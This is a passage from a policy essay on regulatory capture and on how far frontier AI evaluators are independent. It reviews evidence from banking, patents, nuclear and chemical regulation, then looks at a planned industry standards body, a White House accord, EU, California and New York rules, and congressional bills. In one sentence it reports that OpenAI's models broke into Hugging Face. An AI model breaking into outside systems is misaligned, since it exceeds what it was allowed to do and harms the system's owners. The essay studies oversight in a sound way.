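The explanation for the leniency changed between versions of the research. The first version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version emphasizes that state examiners worried about the local economy and had less money and fewer skilled staff. They were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and the researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

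An examiner can therefore go easy on a company without any bribe or job offer. A national AI regulator worried about losing the country's lead in AI would have a similar reason to be lenient, probably when competition was pushing laboratories to take more risks.

### Do future jobs make regulators lenient?

Researchers who studied individual careers have found leniency toward future employers in some professions and the opposite in others. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied US patent examiners, some of whom later joined law firms that file patent applications. These examiners had granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and the extra patents seem to have been of lower quality. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts also gave inflated ratings to companies they later joined.

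DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyer on the case later left for a law firm that defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers based in Washington were an exception, showing some signs of leniency before such a move.

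Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more banking regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks may have hired them because they understood strict rules, rather than to reward them for being lenient.

The difference may lie in what future employers can see. A government lawyer who wins a hard case shows local law firms how good they are. A patent examiner who approves a doubtful application pleases one firm, and hardly anyone else notices. If so, an AI evaluator who publishes findings can build a career by being rigorous, while one who works privately with a single laboratory and hopes to join it has more reason to please it, as the patent examiner does. Nobody has yet tested this on AI evaluators.

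### Regulators that had to promote the industry too

Some regulators have had legal duties that created a conflict of interest. Governments have split up several of these regulators, usually after a disaster or years of criticism.

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975 with many of the same staff. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that the new regulator still had some of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

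The regulator became much stricter after that, and the United States has not had another nuclear power accident as serious. Operators also improved their training and equipment, so the split doesn't fully explain the safety record. By 2024, Congress was worried that the regulator was too strict, and told it to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore drilling sites, collected billions of dollars in royalties and regulated the safety of the same wells. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department divided these jobs among three bodies so that safety staff no longer answered to the officials who collected royalties. Yet in 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing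 weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced environmental rules.

Japan's nuclear safety agency used to belong to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry called the 2011 Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed the close ties between regulators and the plant's operator. A separate Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012 with stricter standards. In November 2024, it rejected a reactor restart for the first time under those standards because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

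That refusal changed a decision, so it is better evidence than a new organization chart. But the authority still depends on the companies for data. In January 2026, after the authority had begun looking into a tip from outside, Chubu Electric admitted that it might have improperly selected the earthquake simulations it used to show that its Hamaoka plant was safe. Alder was similarly selective when it reported only the lowest of its five scores.

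None of these cases has a comparison group, and each split came with other changes, such as new rules or leaders. The cases suggest that a split removes one reason to be lenient but doesn't give the new agency expertise, money or its own data. The question matters for AI now because the US government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

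### When an industry polices itself

After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical makers set up a program called Responsible Care. Members of the main US trade association had to commit to the program's codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association had no real penalty for members that didn't.

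King and Lenox (2000) used US government records of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join, so some members may have had harder problems to fix. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to adjust for differences in who joined and still found that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than they otherwise would have.

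In a separate study, the same two researchers found that the program substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks a company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. An AI industry body might likewise do well at preventing model theft, which every laboratory wants to stop, and much less well at preventing harm to strangers.

Official pressure can make self-policing work better. Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep that promise when inspectors were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat from the regulator. Sites with a poor record were less likely to follow through, although they had the most to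 fix. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The US nuclear industry shows how a government regulator and an industry body can work together. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and privately rates them. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, because managers could ignore it until the government acted. In 1987, the regulator shut the plant after finding that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's chief executive soon left.

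### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

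The White House considered having the SEC oversee an AI standards body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

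| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal | None |
| Who has to take part | Brokerage firms that deal with the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Who pays | Mostly the firms it regulates | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
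| Who sits on the board | More public governors than industry ones | Would include independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Power over a company that fails | Can fine, suspend or expel it | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Not set out |

The companies call their model FINRA-style but have not yet adopted the features that give FINRA its authority. A brokerage firm can't avoid FINRA's rules by declining to join, and the SEC has to approve those rules. Without similar requirements, a lab could leave the new body just before a bad result.

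FINRA still has critics despite its stronger position. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favoring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, while SLCG, a consulting firm, thought at least 13 deserved it. Zero is surprisingly low, even though SLCG may have an interest in finding fault because it advises people involved in securities lawsuits.

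The planned authority's work would include turning the laboratories' voluntary promises into detailed standards, setting rules for reporting incidents, and setting qualifications for outside auditors, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The qualifications could keep out incompetent auditors, but they could also let the laboratories decide who is qualified to judge them. If the laboratories control the authority, an auditor would have to worry about losing the right to work in the field as well as losing a client. The working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISI does now.

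Stigler's theory also raises the possibility that the authority could keep out competitors. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect small companies and universities. But a new company that reached the frontier would have to meet standards its established rivals had helped write. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta competes with all three founders, so its objection could reflect a real danger of exclusion, a wish for lighter rules, or both.

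The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends using only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining a safe or properly tested model, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would remove the industry's most direct financial influence over the standards. The authority would still need the power to access models and make companies fix the problems it found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that fixes should be mandatory and that testers need a way to tell outsiders about failed checks.

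### People who move between laboratories and evaluators

金融界 reports that the founders have approached Sriram Krishnan about running the authority. Krishnan was a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and then advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. That background would help the authority deal with companies and government, but he would know the industry mainly from working with investors and policymakers who wanted it to grow.

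Moves like this are common in AI. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, where she became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

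There is a strong case for letting an AI institute hire from laboratories, because someone who has trained a model knows where a rushed team is likely to cut corners. The lenient state bank examiners lacked skills as well as toughness. An institute that refused to hire anyone from a laboratory could easily end up with independent staff who didn't know what to ask for.

According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The administration had been in a public dispute with Anthropic, so its objection to Burns may have had little to do with the independence of testing.

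Narrower rules could deal with most of the problem. Shares are probably the most urgent issue, because people often keep them after leaving a company. Suppose an evaluator on a public salary of $150,000 still owns $2 million of Alder's stock. A report that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost the evaluator $200,000, more than a year's pay. An institute could require new staff to sell such shares and bar them from evaluating their former employer for a few years.

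Evaluators' next jobs are harder to regulate. A one-year ban on joining a company they have just evaluated would weaken the temptation that seems to have affected the patent examiners, but it would put off good recruits unless the institute paid them during the wait. Copying the banks' rotation would be cheaper. Two evaluators with different funders and backgrounds could take turns at the same laboratory, and outsiders could use any persistent gap between their findings to decide which one to look at more closely.

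## What do current laws and agreements require?

No law or agreement now in force stops a frontier laboratory from choosing its own outside assessor or formally requires it to wait for a regulator's approval before a release. The White House accord and the European Union's code of practice do call for assessors to report to the board, and bills in Congress would go much further.

### The White House accord

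On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

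- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of the above and makes sure that problems get fixed

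This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. At Alder, the safety team would run the hacking tests, a second team would check that the first had made ten attempts at each task, and an outside auditor would examine both teams' work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the internal team as "empowered," but none of the four layers lets that team stop a release or protects its members' pay from the managers they check.

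Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the board committee. The four layers do not include publishing the findings, so an unfavorable report could stay inside the company. The accord creates no new legal requirements. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and possibly a claim that it had misled customers or investors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions that laws or regulations might follow.

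The accord originally had no dates. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
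| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

An auditor who starts work on December 31 may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against, which the company will write itself. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies and the government have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). New York's hiring law had a similar weakness, because employers could avoid an audit by deciding that the law did not cover their tool.

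### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

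The code's safety chapter gives different people responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the whole process works. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it and may not also run research or product development. Of the rules now in force, this one most clearly separates the people who judge a model from the people who want to launch it.

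Someone such as a chief audit executive then has to assure the board, or another independent body, that the company's risk process is adequate. This person needs the support of an internal audit unit or its equivalent. Under the code, companies should also give risk assessors enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions, and should not retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

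Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

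Both exceptions are reasonable, since outside evaluators are scarce and many releases are small updates. But the company is the first to judge whether they apply. Suppose Alder's last model passed because the team made only one attempt at each hacking task. If Alder now argues that its next model is no more dangerous than the last one, it may rely on that flawed result without an outsider ever checking it.

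The company appoints the evaluator and explains its choice in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The report is due by about the time the model goes on sale, and the Office does not have to approve the model first. The public gets a summary only if publishing it would help people assess or reduce the risk.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's annual revenue were $10 billion, the largest fine would be $300 million. If a delay would cost Alder $100 million, as in the earlier liability example, the maximum fine would make waiting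 cheaper only if Alder thought its chance of getting that fine was above one in three.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, and the company must disclose the extent of their involvement when it releases a new frontier model. But the law does not require companies to use outside assessors. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

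Unlike the White House accord, SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reporting only the lowest of five test scores might well count as misleading. Alder could still legally raise the limit from 45 to 55, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

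The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

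These protections would probably have covered the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, if they reasonably believed that a catastrophe was possible. They are much less useful to someone in the position of the researchers OpenAI fired in October, because the law does not protect employees who report to outside evaluators such as METR. The definition of catastrophe is also narrow, requiring a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

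Compliance can depend on how a company interprets its own framework, and vague wording makes violations harder to prove. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

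*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviews the first year of California's SB 53. It describes a bargain in which companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report considers the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Government checking is currently weak because the law gives no state body a routine right to test a model.

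### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

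New York's amended law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Like California's law, it lets the company decide whether an outsider assesses a model. It does not include California's whistleblower provisions.

The old ban would have made it illegal to release some models, but the company would still have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The ban's main effect might have come after a release, when a court could ask why the company had gone ahead.

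### Bills in Congress

A June 2026 executive order asks for about a month of federal access to some AI models before their public release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In August, the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through its framework for evaluating models but declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public therefore cannot use the framework to check the results.

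Congress has not yet made any review mandatory. A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. A Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

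Three proposals were still under consideration in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and before the company used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
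- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model before release. Independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use verification organizations, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR would give the regulator the most power, because a model could not be released until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that companies may already be waiting for informal approval. Under SAFE, a release would go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary blocked it.

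SAFE would also cover internal use, so it could apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which never went on sale. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If major models come out about every 110 days, a company could release five before then.

If the current Congress doesn't pass these proposals before it ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but they would still need the signature of a president who has resisted new AI safety rules.

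### How the rules compare with the evidence

In the table below, "required" means a company could face a legal penalty for leaving something out, and "encouraged" means it has only promised to include it. A company that signed the EU code can avoid a penalty by showing that it complies with the AI Act in another adequate way. The last three rows show what the bills would do if they became law.

| Instrument | Does someone other than the company choose and pay the assessor? | Does the assessor report to someone outside management? | Can someone outside management stop a release? |
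|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Absent; the company hires the auditor | Encouraged; an independent board committee | Absent |
| EU AI Act and code | Absent; the company appoints the evaluator | Required; the board or another independent body receives assurance | Absent before release; the Commission can have a model withdrawn later |
| California's SB 53 | Absent | Absent for assessors; directors must hear about whistleblowers' reports | Absent |
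| New York's RAISE Act | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Required; government evaluators | Required; the government | Required; the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Required in part; an independent organization tests the model | Required; a regulator runs the evaluation system | Required; no release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Required in part; an independent organization tests the model | Required; a regulator runs the evaluation system | Required; the government can block a model |

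No rule in force has an entry in the first column, although the Gujarat experiment gives better evidence for this kind of change than exists for the other two. Under the accord, the client can choose a different auditor the next year, much as clients could under Gujarat's old system. MONITOR and FRONTIER could have the same problem if companies can choose among several verification organizations.

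The European Commission has the legal power to copy another part of the Gujarat reform by appointing experts to repeat a random share of a company's evaluations. Even a few surprise checks a year could help, as they seem to have done in Gujarat. Evaluators will have much less reason to expect a check if the Commission evaluates a model only after a scandal.

The accord and the EU code both follow standard advice by having findings sent to the board. However, in one experiment, internal auditors gave the audit committee softer fraud ratings, apparently partly because they feared retaliation. The EU code partly addresses this, since it calls for independent assessors and bars some kinds of retaliation, but the accord does neither.

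Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee currently has a veto with legal backing, under the company's memorandum with California's attorney general. The Boeing case suggests that giving more people a legal veto might change little if they are afraid to use it. MONITOR would avoid much of that problem because nobody would have to speak up to keep a model off the market. It would also make the regulator's incentives much more important. Like CAISI, the new regulator would belong to the Commerce Department, so it could face the same pressure to put American business first.

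### Voluntary or binding?

Voluntary rules can start sooner than laws. The companies signed the accord less than three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and they have promised to hire auditors three months after that. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

Voluntary rules are also easier to change than laws. If a law had required Alder's test of 50 hacking tasks, Alder might have to keep running it long after every new model could solve all 50. Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers may lock in a bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

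Expertise is scarce too, and most of it is inside the companies. Six companies agreed on December 3 to hire auditors within four weeks, but very few organizations have experience auditing a frontier model. A law requiring the same of every developer would not quickly create more of these organizations. The Carnegie report itself shows how small the field is. Since working on it, one of its 13 writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its five advisers has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

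The main argument for binding rules is that companies can abandon voluntary ones when they become expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it began to doubt that it could build the required safeguards alone. Microsoft and Amazon are outside the accord, and a signatory that delays a model for its auditor may lose customers to them. A law would impose the same delay on every company it covered. Experience in other industries also favors binding rules. Chemical companies in the Responsible Care program cut pollution more slowly than their competitors while nobody checked on them.

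A binding rule needs a penalty large enough to influence a company's decision, though. If a delay would cost Alder $100 million, a $1 million fine in California or New York would hardly affect its choice, even if Alder were certain to pay it, and the bad publicity might matter more than the fine.

The arguments for flexibility are strongest for the content of safety tests, which can be out of date within months, and weaker for rules about who picks the auditor, who can fire the auditor and who can stop a release. A legislature could set those rules in law and let a regulator update the tests. It could also phase in the rules as more auditors become available, perhaps starting with the few companies that train the most capable models.
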